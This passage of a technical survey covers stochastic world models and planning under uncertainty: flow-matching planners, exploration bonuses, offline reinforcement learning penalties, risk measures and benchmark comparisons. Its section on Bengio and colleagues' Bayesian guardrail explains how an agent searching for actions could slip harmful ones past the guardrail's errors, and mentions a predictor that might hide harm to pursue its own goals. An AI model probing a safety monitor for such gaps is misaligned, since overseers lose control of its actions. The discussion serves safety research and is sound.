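In *EpicWorldModel*, Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA that samples futures and used it to plan. They illustrate why sampling is needed with a robot that must reach a fridge outside its field of view. If the fridge stood on the right in the training kitchens, a deterministic model predicts a fridge on the right, even in a kitchen where it stands on the left.

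Their model uses flow matching, which learns how to move random noise until it becomes a plausible future. Let z⁰ be a sample of noise and z¹ the encoded future from a recording. For a number τ between 0 and 1, training mixes the two,

z^τ = (1 − τ)z⁰ + τz¹,

and the network learns to predict the velocity, z¹ − z⁰, from the mixture, τ, the recent frames and the planned actions. To sample a future, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocities from τ = 0 to τ = 1.

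Training minimises squared error, yet the samples do not end up at the average future. For example, suppose a single number will be either −2 or +2 with equal probability. At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise and contains no information about the outcome, so the predicted velocity points towards the average, 0. At τ = 0.5, 98% of mixtures with the value 0.5 come from the future at +2, and the predicted velocity there is about +2.9. At −0.5, it is about −2.9. The network weights each future by how likely it is given the current mixture, so samples above 0 are carried towards +2 and samples below 0 towards −2, and they finish near one of those values.

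Following the velocities takes several passes through the network, up to ten in these tests. A faster version learns the average velocity over a longer stretch and usually needs two passes.

The planner runs CEM with the score

average of ‖z¹ − z_goal‖² over the sampled futures − βU,

and picks the lowest. Here z_goal is the encoded goal image, and U is the variance between the samples, averaged over all features. Training keeps each feature close to a standard normal distribution, so U is near 0 when the samples agree and near 1 when the action and the recent frames provide no information about the future. The term βU is an exploration bonus: it favours actions that lead to parts of the room the robot cannot yet predict, where a hidden fridge might be.

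The first part of the score already contains U, because when averaged over features it equals the squared distance from the mean future to the goal, plus the variance. A planner with β = 0 therefore avoids uncertain results, while the bonus favors them. The program rescales the two terms before subtracting one from the other, so we cannot tell from the value of β which effect is stronger.

### Finding the fridge

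Feng, Ost and colleagues tested the planner in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, where a robot had to drive to a fridge. They trained LeWM and two stochastic models on 500 human demonstrations. The three models used the same fixed image encoder and differed only in the predictor. Each planner made 15 attempts from each of four distances. The table gives success rates for LeWM and the faster stochastic model.

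| Distance at the start | LeWM | LeWM, three times the candidates | Stochastic model, no bonus | Stochastic model, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 60.0% | 93.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.92 m | 46.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1.26 m | 53.3% | 40.0% | 46.7% | 80.0% |
| 1.46 m | 20.0% | 25.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Average | 45.0% | 58.3% | 71.7% | 80.0% |

The stochastic model without a bonus succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts, compared with 27 for LeWM. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would appear only about three times in 1,000. The bonus added five successes, all at 1.26 m, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The slower stochastic model, with the bonus, succeeded in 90.0% of attempts.

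The control with more candidates is less convincing. It is meant to show that having less computation was not the only reason LeWM lost, and at the two longer distances the extra candidates barely helped or seemed to hurt. But the paper gives only 8 to 12 attempts per distance for this control, and one of its scores, 93.3%, is impossible with so few. The remaining gap of 13 points could be due to chance. Even with triple the candidates, LeWM still uses less computation than the stochastic planner, which needs at least ten passes through its network for each candidate.

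A better-matched comparison comes from a large simulated maze in which the agent sees only its surroundings. Raising LeWM's candidates from 300 to 6,000 increased its success from 64.0% to 74.0%. The stochastic model, using about as much computation as LeWM with 6,000 candidates, reached 76.5% without the bonus and 83.5% with it. Most of the stochastic model's advantage over LeWM at similar computation in this maze therefore came from the bonus, although each figure is from a single run. On a harder maze with a four-legged robot, neither the stochastic model nor the extra candidates gave a clear improvement.

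### Better results with the goal in plain view

If sampled futures helped mainly by accounting for goals the robot couldn't see, their advantage should disappear when the fridge is visible from the start. Feng, Ost and colleagues checked this in 39 kitchen attempts by measuring how much of the fridge was visible in the first image.

| Share of the fridge visible | LeWM | Stochastic model, no bonus | Stochastic model, with bonus |
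|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 50% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50–80% | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 80–95% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| At least 95% | 10 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

With the fridge in plain view, the stochastic model still succeeded in 21 of 22 attempts, while LeWM succeeded in 10. Without the bonus, the stochastic model had 16 more successes than LeWM overall, and 11 of them came from these attempts, so hidden goals cannot explain the whole difference. Flow matching may have produced a more accurate predictor from the same 500 demonstrations. Scoring each plan on several samples may also have averaged out some of the errors that a planner would otherwise exploit, or the built-in penalty on variance may have steered the robot away from movements that the model predicted poorly. The experiments do not separate these possibilities. Planning with the mean of the sampled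 futures, with everything else unchanged, would be a useful test.

The bonus worked more as its designers intended. It raised success from one of six attempts to five of six when the fridge was mostly hidden, and lowered it slightly when the fridge was visible and there was nothing left to find. But with so few attempts, even a useless bonus would raise or lower success by at least as much as in the hidden-fridge test about 8% of the time.

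### When training leaves the random part unused

A model can have a random part and still predict only one future. In PlaNet's training bound, the KL term is zero if the encoder does not use the image and outputs the prior, but the latent state s then carries no information about what happened. Training can settle on this solution when recording an outcome in s would increase the KL term more than it would reduce the reconstruction error.

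PlaNet's loss for each pixel is half the squared difference between the predicted and the real brightness. Suppose a slip changes four pixels, each by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model predicts the average of the two outcomes, the expected squared error is 0.21 per pixel, so the expected loss on these pixels is ½ × 4 × 0.21 = 0.42. Recording the slip in s removes that loss but adds 0.61 in KL divergence, so predicting the blurred average gives a lower total loss. If the slip changes 40 pixels, the loss from predicting the average rises to 4.2, and recording the slip gives the lower total. The model can therefore leave a small object out of the random part of its state, even one that matters a great deal to the task, because the object fills so little of the image.

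Two features of PlaNet work against this. The current image can reach the reconstruction only through the sampled s, which prevents what Hafner and colleagues call a deterministic shortcut. The program also applies no penalty to a KL divergence below 3 nats per step (nats are units of information based on the natural logarithm), so recording the slip would add no penalty if s recorded little else. However, while the divergence stays below 3 nats, the KL term does not train the prior either, so the model may sample slips at the wrong rate.

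The codes in Stochastic MuZero can also shrink to a single outcome. This is correct in Go, but it would be a failure in a game with rare chance events. Flow matching avoids this problem because it does not penalize the model for using its noise. An engineer can check any of these models for the problem by sampling many rollouts of the same actions and comparing their spread with the spread of repeated trials in the world. *EpicWorldModel* does not report such a test. It measures how close the nearest of many samples came to the real future, and a model with far too much spread could do well on that measure.

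### Samples cannot make up for missing data

A random latent state represents chance and hidden facts to the extent that the training data contain them, but it does not represent ignorance of the dynamics. For example, a prior trained on only two drags, both successful, predicts "moved" every time, so no sampled future contains a slip.

Huang suggests that samples from VJEPA can serve a similar purpose to an ensemble without requiring several models. This works for uncertainty that comes from chance, but the samples all come from one set of learned weights, so they can all be wrong about an unfamiliar action in the same way.

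The variance in *EpicWorldModel* has the same limit, and it also attracts the robot to purely random events, such as the coin toss that Chua and colleagues warn about. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a curious agent meets an endless source of random images. Feng, Ost and colleagues justify the bonus as a stand-in for expected information gain, treating the noise sample as a hidden fact about the world that an observation would reveal. This reasoning applies to an unseen object, such as a fridge behind a cupboard, but not to a random event such as a coin toss.

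Some systems add an ensemble to a model that already has random latent states. Feng, Ost and colleagues mention Plan2Explore (2020), which sends the agent to places where several latent predictors disagree, and DreamerV3-XP (2025), which gives DreamerV3 a bonus for disagreement about the reward. Unlike the variance between samples, this disagreement tends to fade once the predictors have seen enough of a noisy television.

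## What should a planner do with the uncertainty it is given?

To choose an action, a planner needs a rule that turns the predicted spread of outcomes into a score. Two planners with the same model and the same samples can make opposite choices if their rules differ. Suppose an ensemble rolls out two plans. Its members' predicted returns average 10 for plan A, with a standard deviation of 4, and 8 for plan B, with a standard deviation of 1.

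A planner that compares only average returns picks A. One that subtracts λ times the disagreement compares 10 − 4λ with 8 − λ, so it switches to B when λ is above 2/3. One that adds β times the disagreement, to explore where the model is uncertain, compares 10 + 4β with 8 + β, so it prefers A by a wider margin.

The fourth rule is to stop a rollout when the disagreement passes a limit. If A's rollout stops halfway, after earning 6, the choice depends on how the planner values the rest. A scores 6 and loses if the planner counts the rest as zero, but scores 11 and wins if a critic estimates it at 5.

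The right values of λ, β and the limit depend on where the ensemble's spread comes from and on whether the agent can learn by trial and error, so they can't be determined from the ensemble alone.

### Penalising chance and penalising ignorance

Suppose a robot will run plan A 100 times. If the standard deviation of 4 comes from chance, good and bad runs mostly cancel, and the total return averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of 40. If it comes from ignorance, every run shares the same unknown error, and the standard deviation of the total is 400. But the robot would then learn what A is worth from the first few runs, and it could switch to B.

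A penalty on chance is therefore a preference for dependable results that remains however much data the planner has. A penalty on ignorance fades as data come in, and it also counters the optimizer's curse. A planner that penalises total variance applies both penalties, and because the one on chance remains, it will still avoid the slippery cup after a million drags. PETS averages over both kinds of uncertainty and penalises neither.

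Standard deviation is a crude measure of bad luck because it counts good surprises too. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) counts only the bad end. At the 10% level, it is the average return over the worst 10% of outcomes. Compare three delivery routes:

| Route | Possible returns | Mean | Standard deviation | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 (95%) or −20 (5%) | 10.4 | 7.0 | −4 |
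| 3 | 8.8 (95%) or 40.8 (5%) | 10.4 | 7.0 | 8.8 |

For route 2, half of the worst 10% of trips lose 20 and half gain 12, so their average is −4. A planner that subtracts one standard deviation from the mean gives routes 2 and 3 the same score, 3.4, and chooses route 1. A planner that maximises CVaR chooses route 3.

At the 100% level, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as the level approaches zero it becomes the worst case. Estimating CVaR at low levels requires many samples. With 20 particles per plan, as in PETS, the worst 10% is two particles, and 36% of the time none of the 20 would include route 2's loss.

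### Pessimism when the data are fixed

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent entirely on recorded data. The agent cannot test a plan that looks too good, so no new data correct the model before the agent is deployed. Two methods from May 2020 address this problem by making the model itself pessimistic.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from every simulated reward:

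r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u(s, a) is an upper limit on the distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, and λ converts that distance into lost reward. Write J(π) for a policy's real return, J̃(π) for its penalised return in the model, and ε(π) for the total of u that it collects there. If π̂ is the policy with the highest penalised return, then for any other policy π,

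J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λε(π).

The first step holds because the penalty is at least as large as any overestimate by the model. The second holds because π̂ has the highest penalised return. The third holds because the model may underestimate π's return by up to λε(π), and the penalty subtracts another λε(π). The result guarantees that π̂ does nearly as well as the policy that made the recordings, since the model should be accurate where that policy went.

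The penalty given by the theory is too large to use. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, λ is 99. If the model assigns 1% of the probability to the wrong outcomes, u is 0.02 and the penalty λu is 1.98, which is more than the maximum reward for a step. Yu and colleagues therefore tune λ by hand.

They also have no estimator that meets the theory's condition on u, so they use the largest standard deviation that any member of an ensemble predicts. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that this measures aleatoric uncertainty. If five members confidently predicted five different next states, the penalty would be close to zero. The test robots move with almost no randomness, so a large predicted variance probably reflects a poor fit, which may be why the measure worked.

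On D4RL, a standard benchmark where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100, the penalty raised MBPO's average score on 11 of 12 datasets. The clearest gain came when a simulated four-legged robot, trained on recordings of running straight ahead, had to run at a 30-degree angle. It scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without, while the best recorded run would have scored 2,312. But on one D4RL dataset of a two-legged walker, MBPO with the penalty scored only 17.8, compared with 81.3 for a method that has no world model and keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

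Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a hard boundary instead. Their method marks a state and action as known only if it can guarantee that the model's error there is below a limit. Every unknown pair leads to an added state called HALT, which has no exit and costs the agent a penalty at every step. With enough data and a good planner, the resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by at most about

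(2R / (1 − γ)) × E[γᵀ],

where R is the largest reward and T is the step at which the best policy first enters unknown territory. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 73 if T is 100 and 1.3 if T is 500. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline method can have a much better worst case. Theirs had the best results in 12 of 20 settings, and the best earlier method led in 5.

Suppose a shortcut gains 10 but includes two unfamiliar steps, each with a penalty of 3. Under the soft penalty, the shortcut still gains 4, so the policy takes it. The hard boundary ends the rollout at the first unfamiliar step. Yu and colleagues see the ability to take such shortcuts as an advantage of the soft penalty, and it is if u is about right. If u badly underestimates the danger, the hard boundary may be safer.

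Later work has moved the penalty towards epistemic uncertainty, the kind that comes from limited data. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes one example, a version of MOPO used to train a walking policy for the ANYmal D robot.

### Agents that fail when the model is perfect

If these penalties protect against model errors, a better model should only help. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested the extreme case by replacing the learned model with the exact simulator in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The uncertainty is then zero, and so is every penalty of this kind. The table shows D4RL scores for MOBILE, a leading penalty method, and for RAVL, their proposed fix.

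| Recordings | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, exact model | RAVL, exact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

On five of the nine datasets they tried, MOBILE lost more than 80% of its score. The cause lies in the short rollouts that such methods borrow from MBPO. A critic learns from each simulated transition by the update

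Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s', a').

Some states are so far from the recordings that a rollout of k steps can reach them only on its last step. The update uses the values of these edge-of-reach states as targets but never corrects them, because no rollout continues from there. A policy that maximises Q then moves towards whichever of these states the critic overrates, and the error spreads back to other states. In a small test world, correcting the values of 0.4% of the states was enough to prevent the collapse.

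On D4RL, the critic's values grew so large that model errors could explain them only if the simulated rewards were around 100 million, but those rewards stayed below 10. RAVL trains several critics and uses the lowest of their values as the target. The critics disagree most at the edge of what the simulated rollouts reach, so this penalises uncertainty about values without changing the model.

Sims and colleagues conclude that the older penalties worked largely by accident, since uncertain states and edge-of-reach states both tend to lie far from the data. Higher benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a penalty detects errors in the world model. But the models for this benchmark are unusually accurate, and an agent with a less accurate model may need protection against both model errors and edge-of-reach states.

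### Doing without the penalty

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, from December 2025, questions whether pessimism is needed. It starts with a choice between two levers. The first gives a reward half the time, and the recorded data contains no pulls of the second. An ensemble's predictions vary roughly ten times as much for the second lever, so an agent penalized heavily enough for that variation never pulls it.

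Suppose the second lever's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Pulling either lever 100 times then wins 50 times on average. A policy that tries the second lever ten times, then switches to the first unless the second has paid at least six times, wins about 60 times on average. If the second lever pays just 30% of the time, the same policy wins about 47 times, only about three fewer than pulling the first lever every time.

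The paper's algorithm, NEUBAY, trains a policy to maximise the average return over many plausible models. The policy is a recurrent network, so it can use everything it has observed so far to learn which model fits and adapt its actions. Like the TS∞ version of PETS, NEUBAY keeps the same model throughout each rollout. It stops a rollout only when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recordings.

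The resulting rollouts are long, often running for hundreds of steps, and this reduces the critic's influence. After H simulated steps, the estimated value of an action is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ.

With γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate Q has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 250, so an overrated final state does much less harm in the longer plan.

The tests covered 33 datasets. The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the best rival. For Adroit (a simulated robot hand) and AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze), the comparison includes only rivals that use a world model.

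| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY set a new record on seven datasets, three of them by a statistically significant margin. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour, where there is most to gain from acting differently, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with decent behaviour and little variety.

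Adding a moderate penalty to NEUBAY left its D4RL average almost unchanged, at 80.4, and a strong one lowered it to 57.4. But on one set of hopper recordings, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison favours the version without a penalty, because the other settings were the ones that had worked best for that version.

Stopping rollouts sooner reduced performance far more. When the limit was the 90th percentile of the disagreement in the recordings, the D4RL average fell to 22.5.

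The evidence for adaptation is weaker than the lever example suggests. Without its memory, the policy scored 75.8 on D4RL and 66.8 on NeoRL, and the NeoRL score was slightly higher than with memory. Memory was essential only on AntMaze. The paper also chose two settings for each dataset by testing in the real environment, which is common practice but impossible for a truly offline agent. It recommends bringing penalties back where safety is critical.

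### Seeking out what the model doesn't know

An agent that can collect new data has a reason to prefer uncertain plans, but averaging over the uncertainty can stop it from ever trying them. Curi and colleagues tested planners on a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright, with reward only near the top and a penalty for effort. When the penalty was high, planners that averaged over their uncertainty left the pendulum hanging.

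Suppose one of five models predicts a reward of 20 for a hard swing, the other four predict zero, and swinging carries a penalty of 5. The average predicted return is 4 − 5 = −1, so a planner that uses the average never swings and never gets the data that would show which model is right. An optimistic planner uses the most favorable plausible model, which predicts a return of 15, so it swings. Thompson sampling picks one model at random for each episode and plans as if that model were correct. It would try the swing within ten episodes 89% of the time.

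Curi and colleagues make optimism practical by giving the planner an extra, imaginary control, η, between −1 and 1:

s' = μ(s, a) + βσ(s, a)η + noise.

Here μ is the mean prediction, σ is the epistemic standard deviation and β sets how far from the mean a plausible model can be. The planner chooses η along with the action but does not control the noise, unlike the planner that treated every gamble as a sure win. If an optimistic guess about the dynamics is wrong, the trial produces data that correct the model. But a planner that counts on a lucky draw learns nothing from losing, because its model already had the odds right.

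A bonus that rewards randomness as well as ignorance runs into the noisy-TV problem. *Enter the Void* (Sundar, Luo and Wang, 2025) gives DreamerV3 a planner that generates 256 rollouts of up to 15 steps and picks the one with the best combination of predicted reward and entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted latent states are. The entropy of a fair coin toss stays at 0.69 nats however many tosses the agent has seen, but the agent's uncertainty about the probability of heads shrinks, from a standard deviation of about 0.16 after ten tosses to about 0.016 after 1,000. Plan2Explore's disagreement bonus targets this second kind of uncertainty.

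Sundar and colleagues acknowledge this trap but argue that including the reward in the score keeps the agent from fixating on noise. They also acknowledge a second trap. If a switch opens a door only after a rare sequence of actions that the agent has never tried, the model confidently predicts no change, and the entropy bonus gives the agent no reason to investigate. Their agent finished randomly generated mazes 50% faster than ordinary DreamerV3.

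They also found that an exploring agent can replan too often. If it makes a new plan at every step, it may keep turning back and forth between two unexplored corridors. They therefore added a small network that controls when the agent drops a plan, and on average the agent followed each plan for two or three steps.

### Plans that wait, look and react

The cross-entropy method (CEM) scores fixed lists of actions. Even when it averages over many sampled futures, it uses the same list in all of them, so the score doesn't account for the agent's ability to react to what happens.

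Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 30% chance of stepping into the road, and hitting the pedestrian carries a penalty of 100. The car can brake now, for a penalty of 4. Or it can slow slightly, for a penalty of 1, watch for a second, and still have time to brake hard, for a further penalty of 5.

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Carry on | 30 |
| Brake now | 4 |
| Slow slightly, then carry on | 31 |
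| Slow slightly, then brake hard | 6 |
| Slow slightly, then brake hard only if the pedestrian steps out | 2.5 |

The first four plans are fixed lists of actions, and the best of them is to brake now. The last is a contingent plan, whose later actions depend on what the car observes. Replanning doesn't help a planner that considers only fixed lists, because the car has already braked by the time the planner could replan.

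In general, for a cost C that depends on an action a and an observation o,

minₐ E[C(a, o)] ≥ E[minₐ C(a, o)].

On the left side, the agent must use the same action for every observation, while on the right it can choose an action after observing. Once the car has slowed, the left side is 5 and the right side is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, so the chance to react is worth 3.5.

A contingent plan may branch only on what the agent will have observed by the time it reaches the branch. Without that limit, a planner would repeat the mistake of the one that always picked the good box. The model therefore has to predict observations as well as outcomes.

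Contingent planning can take a great deal of computation. With two possible observations at each of ten steps, a full plan specifies 1,023 decisions instead of the ten in a fixed list of actions. With four possible actions at each decision, there are about a million fixed lists and about 10⁶¹⁶ contingent plans. A planner can keep this manageable by branching only once or twice, or by sampling branches as Stochastic MuZero does. A policy trained on rollouts, like those of Dreamer and NEUBAY, reacts with little computation, but it may react badly to observations that were rare in its training rollouts.

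### Refusing actions that a plausible theory predicts are harmful

Some actions should be rejected even if their average outcome is good. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. The guardrail weights many theories of how the world works by how well they fit the data, and blocks the action if the chance of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory.

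To decide which theories are plausible enough, the guardrail ranks them by their posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are four theories and α is 0.1:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of the running total | Predicted chance of harm |
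|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.00 | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.29 | 2% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.11 | 30% |
| 4 | 5% | 0.05 | 90% |

The first three stay in, so the guardrail's estimate is 30%. The weighted average over all four is 8.6%. With a limit of 10%, the guardrail would block an action that averaging would allow.

The guarantee holds because, in Bayesian learning, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior probability (its probability before any data). So if α is smaller than that product, the true theory always stays in the set, and the real chance of harm is never above the guardrail's estimate. This holds even when the agent's own actions affect what data it sees. A simpler version uses a single cautious theory, but it requires independent data from a fixed source and doesn't establish how much data is enough.

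The guarantee requires extreme caution. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below 0.00005, which keeps even very unlikely theories in the set. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail with that many theories in a game with ten levers, where a reward above a certain size causes an explosion. With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With a medium α, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse, but the guarantee can be meaningless at such values.

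Even with a guardrail that used the true theory, the agent often died when the risk limit was 10% per action. If every action carried that much risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions would be 93%.

The proof also assumes that the true theory is on the list. Nobody can write down such a list for the real world or calculate the posterior exactly, and a neural network that approximates it will make errors. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail will pass can exploit those errors, just as planners exploit errors in a world model. If the guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000, an agent that proposes 1,000 harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues list this among the open problems, along with overcaution and the difficulty of defining harm.

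*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes such a guardrail part of a larger proposal called Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities without goals of its own. One part generates causal theories that explain the data, and another combines them to answer questions. The paper's short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing AI model to estimate limits on harm in worst-case scenarios. It also requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks.

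A fixed limit on the chance of harm doesn't account for the harm that refusing can do. The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares the odds of harm if the system answers with the odds if it abstains. Suppose the chance of harm is 30% with an answer and 29% without one. A fixed limit of 10% would block the answer, although withholding it barely reduces the risk. If the chances are 2% and 0.1%, the same limit would allow an answer that makes harm about 20 times as likely. Comparing the odds ranks the second answer as more dangerous.

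The 2026 paper proves that, under assumptions about training, the process is unlikely to produce a predictor that hides harm to pursue its own goals. The guarantee doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures safety by the posterior that the predictor learns to approximate, so even an honest predictor will miss a hazard if the data and the prior give no sign of it.

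## Do probabilistic models lead to better plans in experiments?

Planners often perform better in experiments with probabilistic models than with deterministic ones, but this does not prove that they made good use of the probabilities. A clean test would run the same planner with each of two models that differ only in whether they predict a distribution. Such tests are rare because the two kinds of model usually also differ in how they are trained. The results also depend on how much uncertainty the task contains.

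### Simulated robots with nothing hidden

In 2018, Chua and colleagues ran the comparison that made probabilistic ensembles popular, testing the PETS planner with each of the four kinds of model in their classification. The tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching and pushing with a seven-jointed arm, and making the half-cheetah run. Ensembles of probabilistic networks did best on every task except the cart and pole. Single probabilistic networks ranked second, ensembles of deterministic networks third, and single deterministic networks last.

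The single probabilistic network's strong performance is odd, because its variance is meant to represent randomness and the simulator has none. The same state and action always lead to the same next state, so the variance must have helped in some other way.

Chua and colleagues also varied how the planner used the predicted spread. The simplest version followed only the average prediction at each step, which made little difference to the final reward when the model was the same. The spread mattered more when the planning horizon was too long. On half-cheetah, planning on single predictions then gave poor results, while planning with particles (sampled trajectories) still worked. Particles drift apart over a long rollout, so the later steps count for less in the comparison between plans, and the planner in effect ignores what it cannot predict.

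### Three ways a predicted variance can help

The planner may use the uncertainty as it should in theory, by averaging over the possible outcomes of each plan. In PETS, discarding the spread of predicted outcomes reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that this averaging was not the main benefit.

Random sampling can help even when the world has no noise, because it can act as regularisation, which makes a system less sensitive to accidental details. Suppose a model wrongly predicts a reward of 10 for placing a cup inside a window 1 mm wide, while a sound plan earns 6. A planner with deterministic predictions aims for the false window. If the rollouts add noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, only about 4% of samples land in the window, so the average predicted reward for aiming there is about 0.4 and the planner chooses the sound plan.

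Finally, the variance changes what the network learns. In the Gaussian loss, each observation pulls on the predicted mean in proportion to

(s' − μ)/σ²,

so a large σ weakens the pull. Suppose a network misses 99 smooth movements by 0.1 each and one collision by 10. Under squared error, the collision accounts for 99% of the loss and dominates training. If σ matches the size of each miss, the collision accounts for only 1% of the squared-error term.

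### Giving the deterministic model better training

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) tested whether better training could make it unnecessary to predict variance. For each of five simulated tasks, they recorded 500 episodes from an agent at several stages of learning. They trained deterministic and probabilistic models on the same recordings and used the same CEM planner with both.

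With ordinary one-step training, probabilistic ensembles did better than deterministic ones, which agrees with the 2018 result. When the researchers instead trained the deterministic networks on their own rollouts of several steps, the deterministic ensembles did as well as the probabilistic ones or better. Training rollouts of three to five steps generally worked best, although the planner looked 50 steps ahead or more on some tasks.

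The comparison is uneven because the probabilistic networks were still trained with a one-step loss. A multi-step loss would be harder to compute for them, since there is no exact formula for passing a distribution through a nonlinear network. They needed noisy training inputs instead, and without the noise, planning with them failed to catch a ball in a cup. They also gained more from ensembles than the deterministic networks did. Better training can therefore make up for a missing variance, but the study leaves open whether predicting a variance would still help if both kinds of model were trained on long rollouts.

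Lutter and colleagues also trained a model of a two-legged walker on recordings of one task, then used it to plan for that task and two others. The maximum score is 1,000.

| Recordings | Ensemble | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Deterministic | 898 | 854 | 395 |
| Standing | Probabilistic | 690 | 426 | 141 |
| Walking | Deterministic | 931 | 869 | 504 |
| Walking | Probabilistic | 783 | 750 | 301 |
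| Running | Deterministic | 865 | 840 | 465 |
| Running | Probabilistic | 669 | 328 | 158 |
| None (exact simulator) | – | 968 | 921 | 590 |

The deterministic ensemble scored higher in all nine combinations, and at least twice as high in four. It also handled less frequent replanning better on the walker and ball-in-cup tasks. Since the deterministic networks were trained on their own rollouts, this may again reflect the training more than the form of the prediction.

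The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement with PETS. On tasks with steps of a hundredth of a second, PETS learned from at most 100,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of motion. The 2021 recordings lasted about one to five hours per task. Uncertainty from lack of data should matter most in the first few trials, and the 2021 study did not reproduce those trials.

Better prediction scores did not reliably lead to better plans. Training on very long rollouts kept lowering the prediction error, but the reward fell on two tasks. On the ball-in-cup task, only a model with coarse time steps earned a high reward, although its error was about ten times that of a model with finer steps. Planning for this task requires a model in which the ball cannot pass through the cup, but the ball's exact path after a bounce matters little.

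Neither kind of model could control a simulated humanoid. The planner found actions that the model predicted would leave the body floating in midair, and it overestimated the reward at almost every step. On the easier ball-in-cup task, it sometimes planned to push the ball through the bottom of the cup. Neither ensembles nor predicted variances prevented these failures, which are cases of model exploitation, like the plans that got worse as CEM kept searching.

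### One deterministic network against an ensemble

Byravan, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Model-Based Planning and Planner Amortization for Continuous Control* that even a single deterministic network could be enough. Their agents learned while acting, using a policy to propose actions and a planner to improve them. The agents controlled a four-legged "ant" and the OP3, a small humanoid with 20 joints.

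The study replaced the deterministic network with a PETS-style probabilistic ensemble and kept the total number of rollouts the same. The ant showed no clear difference. On the OP3, the ensemble did slightly better when the robot had to move into a series of target poses. Ensembles of one, three and five networks performed alike. The deterministic network again had the advantage of multi-step training. The two to four training runs per task may also have been too few to reveal modest differences.

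On a hard task, the quality of the model may hardly matter. Without the learned policy, a CEM planner that used the exact simulator scored only 13 at making the OP3 walk forward, where a good agent scores about 480, because it almost never tried a useful sequence of actions. When a policy proposed actions, planning with a deterministic model slightly improved performance, even on the type of humanoid where the models of Lutter and colleagues had failed.

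Later deterministic systems have gone further. TD-MPC2, which Nicklas Hansen, Hao Su and Xiaolong Wang released in 2023, learned 104 control tasks, including humanoid walking and running, with the same settings for all of them. Its model trains on rollouts of several steps, and its planner looks only three steps ahead and uses a learned estimate of the reward after that. V-JEPA 2-AC, the version of V-JEPA 2 that controls the robot arm described earlier, trained on less than 62 hours of robot video and then picked up and placed objects in two labs that were not in its training data. These results show that a point predictor can be enough, but they don't show that it beats a probabilistic version of the same model.

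*Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) makes a more controlled comparison, using a model that describes each state with codes from a fixed list. A probabilistic version, which learned a probability for each code and sampled from the result, did better than a deterministic version trained on squared error. It also did better than a deterministic version trained with the probabilistic version's classification loss, so the loss alone does not explain the advantage. With continuous states in place of codes, random transitions only sometimes sped up learning. Standard control benchmarks contain little randomness, so sampling probably helped by regularising the model.

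### When the agent cannot see the whole state

The clearest early evidence that randomness in the model helps came from experiments on control from camera images. Hafner and colleagues found that a version of PlaNet with only the recurrent memory, and no random part, did not learn. A version with only the random part did learn, though less well than the full model.

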